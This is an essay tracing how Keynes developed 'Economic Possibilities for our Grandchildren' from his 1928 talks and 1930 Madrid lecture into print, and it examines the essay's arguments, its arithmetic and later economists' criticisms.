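# How Keynes Wrote "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren"

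## From a school talk in 1928 to a lecture in Madrid in 1930

In his short essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the richer countries could solve what he called the economic problem, the human struggle to get enough to live on. Most readers know the essay as the last piece in his book *Essays in Persuasion* (1931). The London weekly *Nation and Athenaeum* had already printed it in two parts in October 1930, and before that Keynes had read versions of it to at least four audiences, the first at a school.

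Keynes gave the first version of the essay nineteen months before the Wall Street crash of October 1929. The published version came out a year into the world depression that followed, and it opens with an attack on the pessimism of the moment.

### Keynes before the slump

Keynes was forty-four in March 1928 and already famous. He had studied mathematics at King's College, Cambridge, worked for two years as a clerk in the India Office, and returned to King's to teach economics. During the First World War he joined the Treasury, which sent him to the Paris peace conference. He came home convinced that the terms imposed on Germany would ruin Europe, and wrote *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (1919) in two months. According to Sánchez-Lissen's study of his books in Spanish, *Las traducciones al castellano de los libros de Keynes* (2017), it sold more than 100,000 copies within a few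 months. From then on he had readers well beyond the universities, and he wrote for them constantly.

The British economy did badly through most of the 1920s. In a typical year after 1921, about one in ten insured workers had no job, while the United States was booming. In 1925 the government returned the pound to the gold standard, fixing its value in gold at the prewar rate. That rate was too high given British prices. Exporters could compete only if costs at home fell, which in practice meant lower wages, and wages did not fall easily. Keynes blamed the return to gold for much of the country's weakness. Sánchez-Lissen describes how, as deflation and unemployment grew, he came to believe that interest rates should stay low more or less permanently.

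Keynes's main work in these years was *A Treatise on Money*, a two-volume study published in October 1930, the same month as the essay. It included a remedy for unemployment. If the central bank keeps interest rates low, firms find it cheaper to borrow and invest, and their investment takes up savings that would otherwise go unused. Firms' losses then shrink and they take on workers. Keynes had not yet reached the theory that made him the most influential economist of the century, which he published in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* in 1936. Jespersen, in a paper on the history of economic thought, places Keynes in "midstream" when he wrote the essay, halfway out of the older economics but less than halfway to the *General Theory*.

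### The talks of 1928

On 17 March 1928 Keynes read a paper to the Essay Society of Winchester College, a boys' boarding school in the south of England. On 22 October he read it again to the Political Economy Club at Cambridge, which he had founded in 1909. Members came by invitation, usually to his rooms at King's, to hear a paper and comment on it. Both dates come from the guide to the collection at King's, Chadwyck-Healey's *A catalogue of the papers of John Maynard Keynes* (1995). Sánchez-Lissen puts the Cambridge talk in 1930, without giving a reason. The catalogue is probably right, because it gives an exact day and the editors of Keynes's *Collected Writings*, in their note to the essay, also say he spoke to the club in 1928.

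It is hard to establish what Keynes said on either occasion, so there is no firm 1928 text to compare with the later ones. The archivists list his handwritten notes without describing them, and the editors name the two societies and say only that there were others.

For the Winchester talk, the Cambridge talk and two more readings in 1930, the archivists list a single set of notes, in a file of speeches numbered PS/4. They give the notes the title of the printed essay, which Keynes may not have used at Winchester. Some of the sheets plainly belong to the Madrid lecture, because in them he addresses a Spanish audience about Spain. A sentence quoted from PS/4 could therefore come from the first talk, the last, or a revision in between.

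Keynes did not take up the subject in response to the slump, though, since he was already speaking on it in 1928, before the crash and the world depression. He may well have had British gloom in mind, which was common at the time.

Keynes also had plenty to say about the present. The same file holds notes for a speech he gave ten days after Winchester, in support of a National Investment Board, and for a debate on socialism at the Liberal Party's summer school that August. On 24 October 1929, the day the panic on Wall Street began, he was due to lecture at Bedford College in London on "British Industry, Unemployment and High Wages". The paper on grandchildren looks like a sideline next to this work. He seems to have put it away for a year and a half after October 1928, as Chadwyck-Healey lists no reading of it again until 31 May 1930. That evening he read it to the Apostles, a secret Cambridge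 discussion society he had belonged to since he was a student. Ten days later he gave it in Madrid.

### The invitation to Spain

The Comité Hispano-Inglés, known in English as the Anglo-Spanish Friendship Society, brought Keynes to Madrid. Ribagorda (2008) tells its history in *El Comité Hispano-Inglés y la Sociedad de Cursos y Conferencias*, using the papers of its president, the Duke of Alba. The duke, the British ambassador and a few aristocrats and businessmen set it up in May 1923 to spread British culture in Spain, with money from the duke and the embassy. From 1925 the Spanish government added 15,000 pesetas a year. The committee held only two or three events a year, but it sought prominent speakers. The first, in November 1924, was Howard Carter, who had found the tomb of Tutankhamun.

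The events took place at the Residencia de Estudiantes, a student residence founded in 1910. Its director, Alberto Jiménez Fraud, wanted Madrid to have something like the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, with tutors, a library, laboratories and a programme of lectures. Salvador Dalí, Federico García Lorca and Luis Buñuel all lived there as young men. Its plain lecture hall held about three hundred people, and the organisers rented a theatre for the most famous speakers.

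Keynes owed his place on the list to John Brande Trend, an English musicologist who had also been at King's. Trend had begun to travel in Spain after the war and was a regular at the Residencia from 1922. He held no office on the committee, but he found speakers for it, travelled out with them and often translated the summaries of their lectures. He thought the committee's taste in English culture was far too conservative, and wanted to counter the influence of the Catholic writers Hilaire Belloc and G. K. Chesterton. In a letter of July 1925, quoted by Ribagorda, Trend had already suggested inviting "Maynard", the anthropologist James Frazer and General Bruce of the Everest expeditions. He added that the committee had probably never heard of any of them. He may have been nearly right about Keynes, since Sánchez-Lissen notes that the Spanish edition of *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*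 had sold just 700 copies by November 1921.

The committee's correspondence with Keynes began in December 1927, three months before he spoke at Winchester and nearly two years before the crash. One series of letters runs to January 1929, and another runs from December 1929 to the lecture. Trend had suggested Keynes even earlier, four years before the crash, so the depression does not explain why the committee wanted him. *Keynes en Madrid y la “delightful people”* (Sellarès, 2020), the fullest account of the visit, presents the invitation as one to a famous economist at a time when Spain was feeling the depression, which does fit the time when he finally went.

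As Trend was not a member, the arrangements fell to the ambassador, Sir George Grahame. Speakers normally received eighty pounds, out of which they paid for their journey. At some point Keynes asked Grahame whether a "fanciful" paper would suit the audience better than a technical one, and Grahame told him that it would. Sellarès does not date the exchange and cites letters from both runs, but in his telling Keynes then went back to a paper two years old, which points to the second. The question was a sensible one. Keynes would be speaking to subscribers, many of them titled, together with students, writers and scientists, in a country whose universities did not yet offer economics as a degree of its own. (Scholars have since made a good deal of the word "fanciful" in arguing over how seriously he meant the essay.)

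### The Madrid lecture

Keynes travelled with his wife, the Russian ballerina Lydia Lopokova, and they stayed at the Ritz. Spain's dictator, Miguel Primo de Rivera, had fallen in January, and the building boom of the 1920s had ended suddenly. In *Siempre Keynes*, Fernández Fernández-Cuesta (2011) cites the historian Santos Juliá, who describes Madrid that year as a city where migrants who had come for work were losing their jobs, and young intellectuals who still wrote for the same magazines were about to join opposing political camps.

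Keynes gave two newspaper interviews. Antonio Bermúdez Cañete talked to him in the lobby of the Ritz for the conservative Catholic daily *El Debate*, which ran the piece on 10 June 1930, the day of the lecture. The economist Luis Olariaga, who had written about Keynes in the liberal *El Sol* ten years earlier, interviewed him for the same paper. The first part of Olariaga's interview also ran on 10 June, and the second ran on the 11th according to Sellarès, or the 12th according to Glick (1984), in *Keynes i Espanya*.

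In his conversation with Olariaga, Keynes discussed almost everything that the lecture left out. In Glick's account, he told *El Sol* that the industrial depression was much more serious than President Hoover's administration had admitted, and that governments were holding up recovery by their monetary policies. He called for cheaper credit and more investment, and said that countries with gold in their vaults ought to use it. He found the Bank of Spain too stubborn on this point, and remarked that nobody keeps a gold reserve as a museum keeps its pictures. Part of Spain's financial world wanted to return the peseta to its old gold value. Keynes advised strongly against that, warning of upheaval and heavy losses, more or less what he believed Britain had brought on itself in 1925.

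At seven that evening he spoke instead about the world a century ahead. The Duke of Alba could not come, so the Duke of Fernán-Núñez introduced him. Keynes presumably lectured in English. The committee had at first wanted its guests to speak French, but by then it usually let them use their own language and printed a summary beforehand for those who could not follow. The subject surprised some of his listeners, who had expected to hear about the crisis.

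Sellarès has compared the drafts at King's, the newspaper reports and a summary that the Residencia's journal published in Spanish in 1932. He concludes that in substance Keynes said in Madrid what he later printed. Keynes argued that if there were no important wars and no important growth in population, the economic problem could be solved, or nearly so, within a hundred years, and people would then face the problem of how to use their freedom. The agreement on this main argument does not necessarily extend to the printed opening on pessimism, which can only date from 1930. Sánchez-Lissen describes the whole diagnosis of the slump from that opening as part of the lecture. She may be right, but her account follows the printed essay so closely that it cannot count as independent evidence.

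Keynes's account of how capital grew must have sounded different to a Spanish audience in Madrid than it had in Cambridge. He traced the modern growth of capital to the gold and silver that Spain brought from the Americas, and Britain's foreign investments to the treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain and carried home in the *Golden Hind* in 1580. (Glick says Drake captured the gold from the Armada in 1588, which is either his mistake or a reporter's.) Keynes had also used the Drake example in *A Treatise on Money*, which he was just finishing.

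The Spanish press mostly received the lecture well. At least eleven papers covered the visit between 7 and 14 June, and most conveyed the lecture's optimism. Madrid journalists described the talk as *amena* (pleasant or entertaining). *El Sol* was delighted with Keynes, but *El Debate* attacked him as a politician and essayist who was not a professor and not on his way to becoming one. The paper was right about his rank, as Keynes never held a chair. It also said that Spain had no need to import foreign economists.

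Keynes and Lopokova stayed on for several days. They dined at the embassy, the Romanian legation and the Duke of Alba's palace, where the guests talked about economics and finance until midnight, and they visited the Prado, Toledo and El Escorial. At the Residencia they also met Jiménez Fraud's eight-year-old daughter, Natalia. Keynes wrote in her autograph album that "colleges are the best thing in the world" and that she was living amid the creation of what was noblest in civilisation. It is a polite note to a child, but close in spirit to the end of the lecture, where he discussed which people would know how to live once nobody had to struggle for a living.

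### From the drafts to the printed essay

The texts that survive from around the time of the lecture are the handwritten notes in PS/4, a typescript in the next file, PS/5, and the Spanish summary. The summary appeared two years after the lecture, but Trend often translated such summaries for the programmes and the journal, so it may go back to a text that Keynes supplied before he spoke. If so, it is good evidence of what he meant to say in June 1930, although the exact words are a translator's.

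According to Sellarès, Keynes first called the lecture "Possible Economic Situation of our Grandchildren", and the heading of the summary, "Posible situación económica de nuestros nietos", is a word-for-word translation. By October he had replaced "Situation" with "Possibilities", which is the better word for a forecast that assumes no great war and no great rise in population. The archivists and the editors of the *Collected Writings* both use the later title for the Madrid lecture, most likely because it is better known.

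A larger change concerns Keynes's remarks about Spain, which are in the notes but not in the printed essay. He supposes that once the age of plenty arrives, Spain could regain its old place at the head of Europe in culture and the art of living. He expects Spanish traditions to withstand abundance much better than those of northern Europe and the United States. In the Spanish version, which Sánchez-Lissen quotes at length, he gives as his reason that Spain has refused to put all its effort into the race for riches, and he says it deserves praise for this.

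Sellarès reads the compliment as a stereotype meant to please the audience. Glick is harsher and sees a romantic foreigner's idea of Spain matching the views of those Spaniards who did not want their country to modernise at all. Both have a point, and Keynes understandably dropped the passage for readers in London.

He did not drop all of it, however. In the Spanish text, two more sentences follow the praise of Spain. There Keynes says that those who chase money may bring everyone to abundance, but the nations able to enjoy it will be the ones that have kept up and perfected the art of living. Both sentences are in the printed essay almost unchanged, with "peoples" in place of "nations" and a further clause about not selling oneself for the means of life. Sánchez-Lissen, following the economist Lucas Beltrán, mistakenly lists them among the parts Keynes removed. Keynes cut the compliment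 to Spain but kept the point it introduced, which became one of the main claims of the finished essay. The notes do not show whether he first thought of it for the Spaniards or had already put it to the boys at Winchester.

The last change is to an image near the end of the essay, where Keynes praises "the delightful people" who can take direct enjoyment in things and compares them to lilies. In one of the handwritten drafts they are "the lilies of the valley", who enjoy breathing the air. In the Spanish summary they are still lilies of the valley, but they neither toil nor idle ("ni se afanan ni se emperezan"). In print they are "the lilies of the field", who toil not, neither do they spin, a phrase from the Sermon on the Mount in the Gospel of Matthew.

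Sellarès thinks Keynes added the biblical wording as a finishing touch for publication. That seems right for the exact quotation, but the sentence in the summary already resembles the Gospel verse. It has the same pair of negatives and mentions toil, and only the second verb differs. Either Keynes was already moving towards Matthew's wording before he left for Madrid, or his translator recognised the verse and brought the sentence closer to it.

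## The first part of the essay: an answer to pessimism

Four months after the Madrid lecture, Keynes published the essay in the *Nation and Athenaeum*, a paper on politics and books that he more or less controlled. Two older papers had merged to form it in February 1921. According to Spartacus Educational's *The Nation*, Joseph Rowntree sold it in April 1923 to a group headed by Keynes, and the editor, H. W. Massingham, resigned because he knew that Keynes supported the Liberal Party. Under Keynes's influence, the paper attacked the Conservative government's economic policies. Leonard Woolf, husband of the novelist Virginia, edited its literary pages for most of the decade.

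According to the New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), Keynes was still chairman when the paper merged with its rival, the New Statesman, in 1931. The paper's last separate issue came out on 21 February that year. In its own history, the New Statesman describes the paper it took over as the mouthpiece of Bloomsbury liberalism. Bloomsbury was the circle of writers and artists to which Keynes and the Woolfs belonged.

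The first instalment of the essay ran on 11 October 1930, on pages 36 and 37, and the second on 18 October, on pages 96 to 98. Keynes divided the text into two parts, which almost certainly match the two instalments. Part I is a little under half of the essay, which fits a first instalment of two pages and a second of three. Part II also begins by restating the forecast that ends part I, as a writer might for readers returning after a week. Anyone who bought only the first issue would therefore have read an argument that the slump was not the end of economic progress, but nothing about how people would spend their leisure.

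### Growing pains

Keynes begins with "a bad attack of economic pessimism". People were saying that the great advance of the nineteenth century was over, that living standards would now rise more slowly, at least in Britain, and that the next ten years were more likely to bring decline than improvement. Keynes thinks they have mistaken the country's growing pains for the rheumatism of old age.

He gives three causes. Industry has been reducing its need for labour faster than displaced workers can find other jobs. The standard of life has improved a little too quickly. And the world's banking and monetary system has kept the rate of interest from falling as fast as it should.

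The last of these, a high interest rate, fits the metaphor badly because growing pains pass by themselves, while an interest rate stays too high until somebody changes the policy. A few lines later Keynes refers to "the disastrous mistakes we have made". Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, points out that at this stage Keynes still blamed long stagnation on rigid wages and failures of monetary policy. Keynes had called for cheaper credit and more investment in his Madrid interview that June, though a reader who took the growing pains literally might conclude that nothing needed doing.

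He then puts a size on the damage. The waste and confusion cost Britain no more than 7½ per cent of its national income, or one shilling and sixpence in every pound of twenty shillings. The remaining 18s. 6d., he adds, is worth as much as the whole pound would have been five or six years earlier. He gives no source for either figure, but together they imply a rate of growth. If 92.5 per cent of what Britain could produce in 1930 equalled all that it could have produced five or six years before, its capacity had been growing by between 1.3 and 1.6 per cent a year. Over a century that would multiply the national income by between 3.7 and 4.8, close to the bottom of the range Keynes forecasts at the end of part I. (The match is loose, because he is talking here about the income of the whole country and there about the standard of life.)

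In *A Treatise on Money*, published the same month, Keynes treated the same losses much more severely. He blamed British monetary policy since 1920 for a decade of unemployment that may have cost more than £1,000 million in lost production. With a better policy, he thought, Britain might have been about as rich as the United States. The two accounts are compatible, since a loss can be very large and still be small beside a century of growth, but the essay gives only the more comforting one.

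Keynes also reminds his readers that British industry produced more in 1929 than ever before, and that Britain had more money left over for new foreign investment that year than any other country, 50 percent more than the United States. He makes fun of those who envied France. Britain could be like France, he says, if it halved its wages, repudiated four-fifths of the national debt and hoarded gold instead of lending it. The joke rests on an argument he made in the *Treatise*. France had rebuilt itself and added to its foreign investments since the war, and he thought this was because prices had run ahead of wages for ten years and employers had kept the difference, not because the French were unusually efficient or thrifty.

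Keynes names his opponents only at this point. He predicts that two opposite kinds of pessimist will both turn out wrong "in our own time". Revolutionaries believe things are so bad that only violent change can help, while reactionaries believe economic and social life is so finely balanced that any experiment is too risky. Keynes was between them, because he wanted experiments but not a revolution.

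Keynes's evidence answers the revolutionaries better than it answers his other opponents. If the existing system has already raised living standards several times over and can do so again, people have a lot to lose by overthrowing it. Against the reactionaries he could have argued that such a system can survive a few experiments, but he leaves readers to work that out. He hardly answers the people in his first paragraph, who expected a bad decade. He says his purpose is not to examine "the present or the near future" and turns to the next hundred years, so someone who expected the 1930s to be miserable could have agreed with the rest of his argument.

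Keynes must have written this opening between January and October 1930, not for the talks of 1928. It cites British output for 1929, calls that year "last year", and mentions "the prevailing world depression". He could have had it ready for Madrid in June or added it when he prepared the essay for the printer.

Some of what follows may be older. The most recent American figure in part I is for 1925, when, according to Keynes, factory output per head was 40 per cent higher than in 1919. That is an odd choice for an essay published late in 1930, but it would have been natural in March 1928, when American work on productivity was new and much discussed. Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides (2010), in *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer*, list four major sets of productivity data that appeared in the United States between May and July 1927. Keynes may not have looked for a newer figure, but the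 passage could well survive from the first version.

### Four thousand years and Drake's £40,000

Keynes argues that from about 2000 BC until roughly 1700, the standard of life of the average person in the civilised parts of the world did not change greatly. There were plagues, famines, wars and some golden intervals, but the best periods were at most twice as good as the others.

His two reasons are that there were remarkably few important inventions and that capital failed to accumulate. Nearly everything that mattered at the start of the modern age was already known at the dawn of history: fire, the plough, the wheel, the sail, bricks, most of the useful metals, banking and mathematics. In the sixteenth century, capital began to grow. Keynes believes this happened because the gold and silver Spain brought from America raised prices, and higher prices raised profits. He leaves out his reasons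 for believing this so as not to "encumber the present argument".

Keynes explained this in the *Treatise*, where he argued that a country builds up wealth fastest when prices rise faster than costs, above all wages. He called this condition profit inflation. Merchants and employers then make unusually high profits and have the means to invest. By his very rough index, English prices in the 1620s were about 40 per cent higher relative to costs than in the first half of the sixteenth century. He thought modern capitalism began in those years.

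Workers paid for part of the extra capital. According to one set of statistics, real wages in England and France halved between 1500 and 1600. Keynes found that hard to believe, but he accepted that most of the gains had gone to the profiteer. He also thought workers could eventually gain far more from the extra capital than they had first lost. The essay leaves all of this out, and capital seems to grow by compound interest alone, at nobody's expense.

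To show what compound interest can do, Keynes starts a calculation with the treasure Drake took from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth, a large shareholder in the voyage, paid off England's foreign debt with her share and had about £40,000 left. She put this into the Levant Company. Its profits funded the founding of the East India Company, whose profits funded the rest of Britain's foreign investment. By 1930 that investment was worth about £4,000 million and earned around 6½ per cent a year. The owners brought half the income home and left the other half abroad, so the total grew by 3¼ per cent a year. According to Keynes, £40,000 growing at that rate since 1580 comes to £4,000 million.

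At 3¼ per cent, the money grows to about £2,900 million in 350 years and would not have reached £4,000 million until 1940. Reaching £4,000 million in 350 years takes a rate of 3.34 per cent. Keynes knew that the calculation was rough. In the *Treatise* he gives a version with £42,000 growing to £4,200 million, offers it to "amuse the curious", and adds a footnote saying that the figures are only orders of magnitude. He also checks it at one date, about 1700, when the £42,000 should have become some £2 million and the three great trading companies had a capital of about £2.15 million. The essay omits the footnote and replaces the single check with a claimed match "at various dates".

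Keynes makes two more slips. He says that this growth has gone on for about 250 years, though 1580 was 350 years earlier. He also ends by saying that every pound Drake brought home has become £100,000, which could be true only of the money Elizabeth invested. Even on the lowest estimate he quotes in the *Treatise* for the gold and silver on board, £300,000, each pound brought home had become only about £13,000.

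The errors do not hurt the general point, since £2,900 million is astonishing enough. But the calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some rate of growth will always connect a small amount in 1580 with a large one in 1930. The match between this rate and the investments' actual growth rate is supposed to impress the reader. However, Keynes had only a rough estimate of the actual rate in his own day, and he assumed it had held since Elizabeth's.

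### Technological unemployment

Before he gives his forecast, Keynes warns of a "new disease", technological unemployment, which he says arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thinks this is compatible with his optimism, because an economy that needs fewer workers to make the same goods is on its way to solving the economic problem, and the people out of work are suffering from the speed of the change.

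Keynes did not invent the term, and did not claim to. The economist Gregory Woirol, quoted by Katselidis and colleagues, traced it to an article by the American economist Sumner Slichter in the *New Republic* of 8 February 1928. The magazine's editors took up Slichter's argument in the same issue, in a passage reprinted in *The New Industrial Revolution and Wages*. They agreed that a good deal of American unemployment came from rising productivity and had little to do with boom and slump. They accepted that workers would gain in the long run, but warned that the short run "may continue for years". Later that month the *New York Times* ran the headline "March of the machine makes idle hands", quoted in History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*.

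The word soon reached Britain. At the end of April 1928 *The Times* of London printed a dispatch from Washington about "technological" unemployment, still in quotation marks. Three weeks later a New Zealand paper, the Thames Star, summarised it in *American Labour* (1928). American factories had produced seven per cent more goods in 1927 than the year before, with five per cent fewer workers. By November, Ebert (1928), in *Man vs. Machine*, was telling American trade unionists that somebody had invented the phrase to describe what was happening to them. His example was a talking machine that sold cigarettes. One chain of drugstores was about to install some 2,500 of them, and Franklin D. Roosevelt sat on the manufacturer's board. Ebert wanted workers to organise for shorter hours and higher wages.

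The term had therefore been in print for two years and eight months when Keynes introduced it to readers of the *Nation and Athenaeum*. Slichter's article came out only five weeks before the talk at Winchester. Keynes could have seen it in time, but he more likely added the term to a later version.

The fear was much older, as *What is Technological Unemployment* (Küsters and Schneider, 2025) shows in its history of the idea. In 1803 the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that machines hurt workers only for a while, because cheaper goods and building the machines create other jobs. His English contemporary David Ricardo at first thought machinery benefited every class, but he changed his mind in 1821, reasoning that money spent on machines might come out of the fund that paid wages. Keynes is closer to Say, since he calls the trouble "only a temporary phase of maladjustment".

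Küsters and Schneider complain that economists have used the term "technological unemployment" loosely ever since. Some use it to mean that particular people lose their jobs, others that unemployment rises across the whole economy, and it is often unclear whether they think the effect lasts. Keynes is clearer than most about the scale, because he compares two speeds in the economy as a whole. He calls the phase "temporary" but does not say how long it might last or how the unemployed would find new work.

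American economists were arguing about that. Most of them expected displaced workers to find other jobs soon. In 1929 Slichter thought the deeper cause of the problem was the movement of wages and interest rates. By 1932 he blamed labour-saving inventions, and argued that wages adjust too slowly for the unemployed to find work quickly.

Keynes had a reason to be careful with the word "temporary". In the *Treatise* he remarks that an economist's "short period" can easily last longer than a man's life, and can be long enough for a nation to rise and fall. A temporary phase that long would be no comfort to anyone out of work in 1930. Bibow adds that the essay does not consider the possibility that people might spend too little to keep everyone employed, which Keynes made the centre of his explanation of unemployment six years later.

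### Four to eight times better off

Part I ends with Keynes's forecast that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" will be between four and eight times as high as in 1930. That requires growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent a year. By his own account, living standards in Europe and the United States had risen about fourfold in the modern age, which is only 0.6 per cent a year if the rise began in 1700. He therefore expected living standards to rise at least as much in the next century as they had in the previous 230 years.

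Keynes relies on two rates of growth. If the world's capital increases by 2 per cent a year, he says, it will grow by half in twenty years and to seven and a half times its size in a hundred. The first figure is right, but the second is slightly high, since 2 per cent compounded over a century gives 7.2. He also thinks it safe to say that technical efficiency in Europe is rising by more than 1 per cent a year. At exactly 1 per cent, output would grow only 2.7 times in a century, well short of four.

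Keynes does not explain how he combined the two. Bibow takes the 1 per cent as a minimum contribution from technology, to which the growth of capital is added, and on that reading the forecast is consistent with Keynes's figures. By a common modern rule of thumb, each extra 1 per cent of capital per worker raises output per worker by about a third of 1 per cent. If the population stayed the same, 2 per cent more capital a year would bring growth in output per worker to about 1.7 per cent a year, and people would be just over five times better off after a century. If the population grew by half a per cent a year, they would be about 4.4 times better off. But if by "technical efficiency" Keynes meant output per worker, the 1 per cent already includes the effect of capital, and the forecast depends on how much more than 1 per cent he had in mind.

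Keynes probably had a good deal more in mind, because the American figures had impressed him. A 40 per cent rise in six years is nearly 6 per cent a year, although a comparison that starts in the first year after a world war may exaggerate the trend. He thought that farming was about to change as much as industry had. He suggests that within his readers' lifetimes people might be able to do all the work of agriculture, mining and manufacture with a quarter of the usual effort. If that took forty years, output per worker in those industries would have to grow by about 3.5 per cent a year, much faster than the forecast requires. His forecast of a four- to eightfold rise looks cautious by comparison, and he says himself that it would not be foolish to imagine far greater progress.

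Keynes turned out to be about right on growth. Bibow finds his prediction "very much in the right ballpark" and judges that the richer countries are on track to reach or pass it by 2030, even though the Second World War broke one of the conditions he set in part II.

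## The second part of the essay: life after the economic problem

Keynes begins part II by supposing, for the sake of argument, that in a hundred years people will be eight times better off on average. This figure, the top of the range he has just forecast, is the first premise of a new argument about what people would do with so much wealth.

Keynes's second premise is that human needs are either absolute, meaning we feel them whatever other people have, or relative, meaning we feel them only because meeting them lifts us above our neighbours. He gives no examples of either. He admits that relative needs may be insatiable, since the standard to beat rises as everyone gets richer, but he thinks people could satisfy their absolute needs, perhaps much sooner than they realise.

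From this Keynes concludes that the economic problem may be solved, or at least be "within sight of solution", within a hundred years. He assumes "no important wars and no important increase in population", both of which matter because wars destroy capital and a larger population has to share it. The struggle for subsistence is therefore, in his view, not "the permanent problem of the human race". A page later he drops the "may" and writes as if the age of leisure were certain to come.

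### From satisfied needs to less work

If the economic problem is only the struggle for subsistence, relative needs do not affect this conclusion, because a man who wants a bigger house than his brother's is not struggling to survive. But an age of leisure also requires people to choose to work less. Someone with plenty to eat might keep working long hours to stay ahead of the neighbours, and might never stop, since Keynes himself said that the desire for superiority may be insatiable.

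Keynes avoids this problem partly by definition. He counts absolute needs as satisfied when "we prefer to devote our further energies to non-economic purposes", so anyone whose absolute needs are satisfied already wants to work less. He would have to show that eight times the income of 1930 would bring people to that point while they still had relative needs, and he offers no evidence that it would.

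Pecchi and Piga collected responses to the essay from sixteen economists in *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), and several of them attack it at this point. Jean-Paul Fitoussi suggests Keynes may have been assuming that once people had enough, the rush to outdo others would come to look like an illness. That fits what Keynes says later about morals. It also means the age of leisure depends on a change in what people admire, as well as on growth.

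Fitoussi doubts that even absolute needs have a limit. People need whatever allows them to take part in their society, and that changes as the society gets richer. They also want goods that meet the same need better, such as better glasses, heating or medicine.

Robert Frank makes a similar point about quality. He describes a man who traded up to a Lexus because he liked its materials and the sound of its doors. The man agreed that a five-year-old Saab would have astonished anyone in 1935. He judged quality by the other cars around him, though he was not trying to outdo anybody, and Frank argues that this kind of demand has no limit. His example is a stronger objection to Keynes than ordinary snobbery would be, because it makes the two classes of need harder to separate. Frank also has Keynes imagining a two-hour working week, which is not in the essay.

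Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, also in Pecchi and Piga, argue that Keynes saw only one of two effects of higher pay. People who earn more per hour can afford more time off, but each hour off costs them more in lost wages. The two effects cancel out in one standard formula, so someone whose wage rises eightfold works the same hours as before. Becker and Rayo think this formula fits the evidence since 1960 fairly well. Owners of property, however, don't lose the income from it when they take time off. Under the same formula, a man who works 48 of his 112 waking hours each week would cut down to fifteen only if he also had a weekly unearned income worth about 58 hours' pay. Becker and Rayo think the English gentlemen of Keynes's day misled him, because they had incomes of that kind and most people never would.

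Keynes also writes about income "on the average" and shows little interest in how it is distributed. Fitoussi points out that if every income rose eightfold, the gap between rich and poor would be eight times as wide. Robert Solow calls Keynes's lack of interest in distribution "a serious flaw". He argues that if machines can easily replace workers, profits will take a growing share of income, and he would like more people to own capital. In 1848 John Stuart Mill had described a similar future, in which the economy no longer grew and people were free to improve the art of living, but he also wanted laws against great concentrations of property, which Keynes does not propose.

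### The fear of a nervous breakdown

Keynes is less cheerful about this future than his reputation suggests. He argues that nature has evolved human beings, "with all our impulses and deepest instincts", to solve the economic problem, and that they will lose their traditional purpose if they solve it. He thinks "with dread" of ordinary people having to discard within a few decades the habits of countless generations, and asks whether to expect a general "nervous breakdown".

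Keynes believes that a nervous breakdown has already started among the wives of well-to-do men in England and the United States, whose wealth has taken away their traditional tasks. Without the spur of necessity, they do not find cooking, cleaning and mending amusing enough, but they cannot find anything more amusing. He also quotes the comic epitaph of an old charwoman who looks forward to doing nothing for ever and ever, in a heaven that rings with psalms she will not have to sing. Keynes replies that life will be tolerable only for those who join in the singing, "and how few of us can sing!"

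The wives are weak evidence that too much leisure makes people unhappy. Wealth had relieved them of housework, but custom kept them out of most other work. Crafts (2021) reports in *The 15-Hour Week* that only about one married woman in ten was in the British labour force in 1931. Some of the wives may have been unhappy because they had no profession, rather than because they had too much leisure.

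Keynes calls the idle rich an "advance guard" who have reached the promised land before everyone else. He thinks most of them have "failed disastrously" there, specifically those with an independent income but "no associations or duties or ties". This qualification suggests that isolation does as much harm as idleness. He then says he feels sure that everyone else will do better "with a little more experience", but he does not explain why the rich, who have had the most experience, have done so badly.

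### The fifteen-hour week

Keynes's remedy is to keep some work, because he thinks "the old Adam" in people will be so strong for many ages to come that they will need it to be contented. They will do more for themselves than the rich do now, and will share whatever paid work is left as widely as possible. He calls this spreading "the bread thin on the butter", reversing the usual phrase because comforts will be plentiful and work scarce. He thinks working three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week, might postpone the problem for a long time.

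Keynes is referring to the problem of leisure. His fifteen-hour week is therefore a guess at how much work people will need for their peace of mind, and he never calculates how much the economy will need from them. Richard Freeman and Edmund Phelps, two more of Pecchi and Piga's contributors, complain that he overlooked the pleasures of work, which for Freeman include meeting people and for Phelps the challenge of new problems. They are only partly right, because Keynes did see that people would miss work, though he treated the need for it as an old habit that a few hours a day would satisfy.

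Bibow points out that "for many ages to come" is a strange phrase for someone who expected a fifteen-hour week to be normal by 2030. Keynes puts no date on the fifteen-hour week and does not say how it fits with the eightfold gain. For people to be eight times better off while working fifteen hours instead of 48, each hour of work would have to produce more than 25 times as much. If output per hour rose only eightfold and hours fell to fifteen, people would be two and a half times better off.

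Crafts finds that British men's average working week, counting holidays, fell from 48 hours in 1931 to about 35 in 2011. By then, a twenty-year-old man could expect 58 per cent more time outside paid work over his lifetime, mostly because of a longer retirement.

### Love of money and purposiveness

Keynes expects morals to change as well. For two hundred years, he argues, people have treated some of the most distasteful human qualities as the highest virtues. When the accumulation of wealth no longer matters much to society, they will be able to judge the love of money honestly. He does not object to wanting money for what it can buy, but he calls the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", a matter for specialists in mental disease. People will also be free to drop the customs and economic practices that distribute wealth unjustly but help capital to grow.

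Pecchi and Piga think Keynes should have paid more attention to his old teacher, the economist Alfred Marshall. Marshall believed that the best businessmen want money chiefly as proof that they have succeeded. Keynes's distinction between wanting money to spend and wanting it to hoard does not quite cover such men.

Keynes sees a more general trait behind the love of money, purposiveness, which means caring more about the remote results of an action than about its own quality or its immediate effects. The purposive man does not love his cat, only the cat's kittens, or rather only the kittens' kittens, and so on "to the end of cat-dom". His jam is always for tomorrow. He tries to win "a spurious and delusive immortality" for his actions by pushing his interest in them into the future.

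Keynes illustrates this with a scene from Lewis Carroll's novel *Sylvie and Bruno*. A tailor comes to collect a bill that has been doubling every year and now stands at £2,000. The Professor offers to pay, but asks whether the tailor would rather wait another year and get £4,000. The tailor decides to wait. The Professor tells the children that he will never have to pay, because it is always worth waiting another year to get twice as much.

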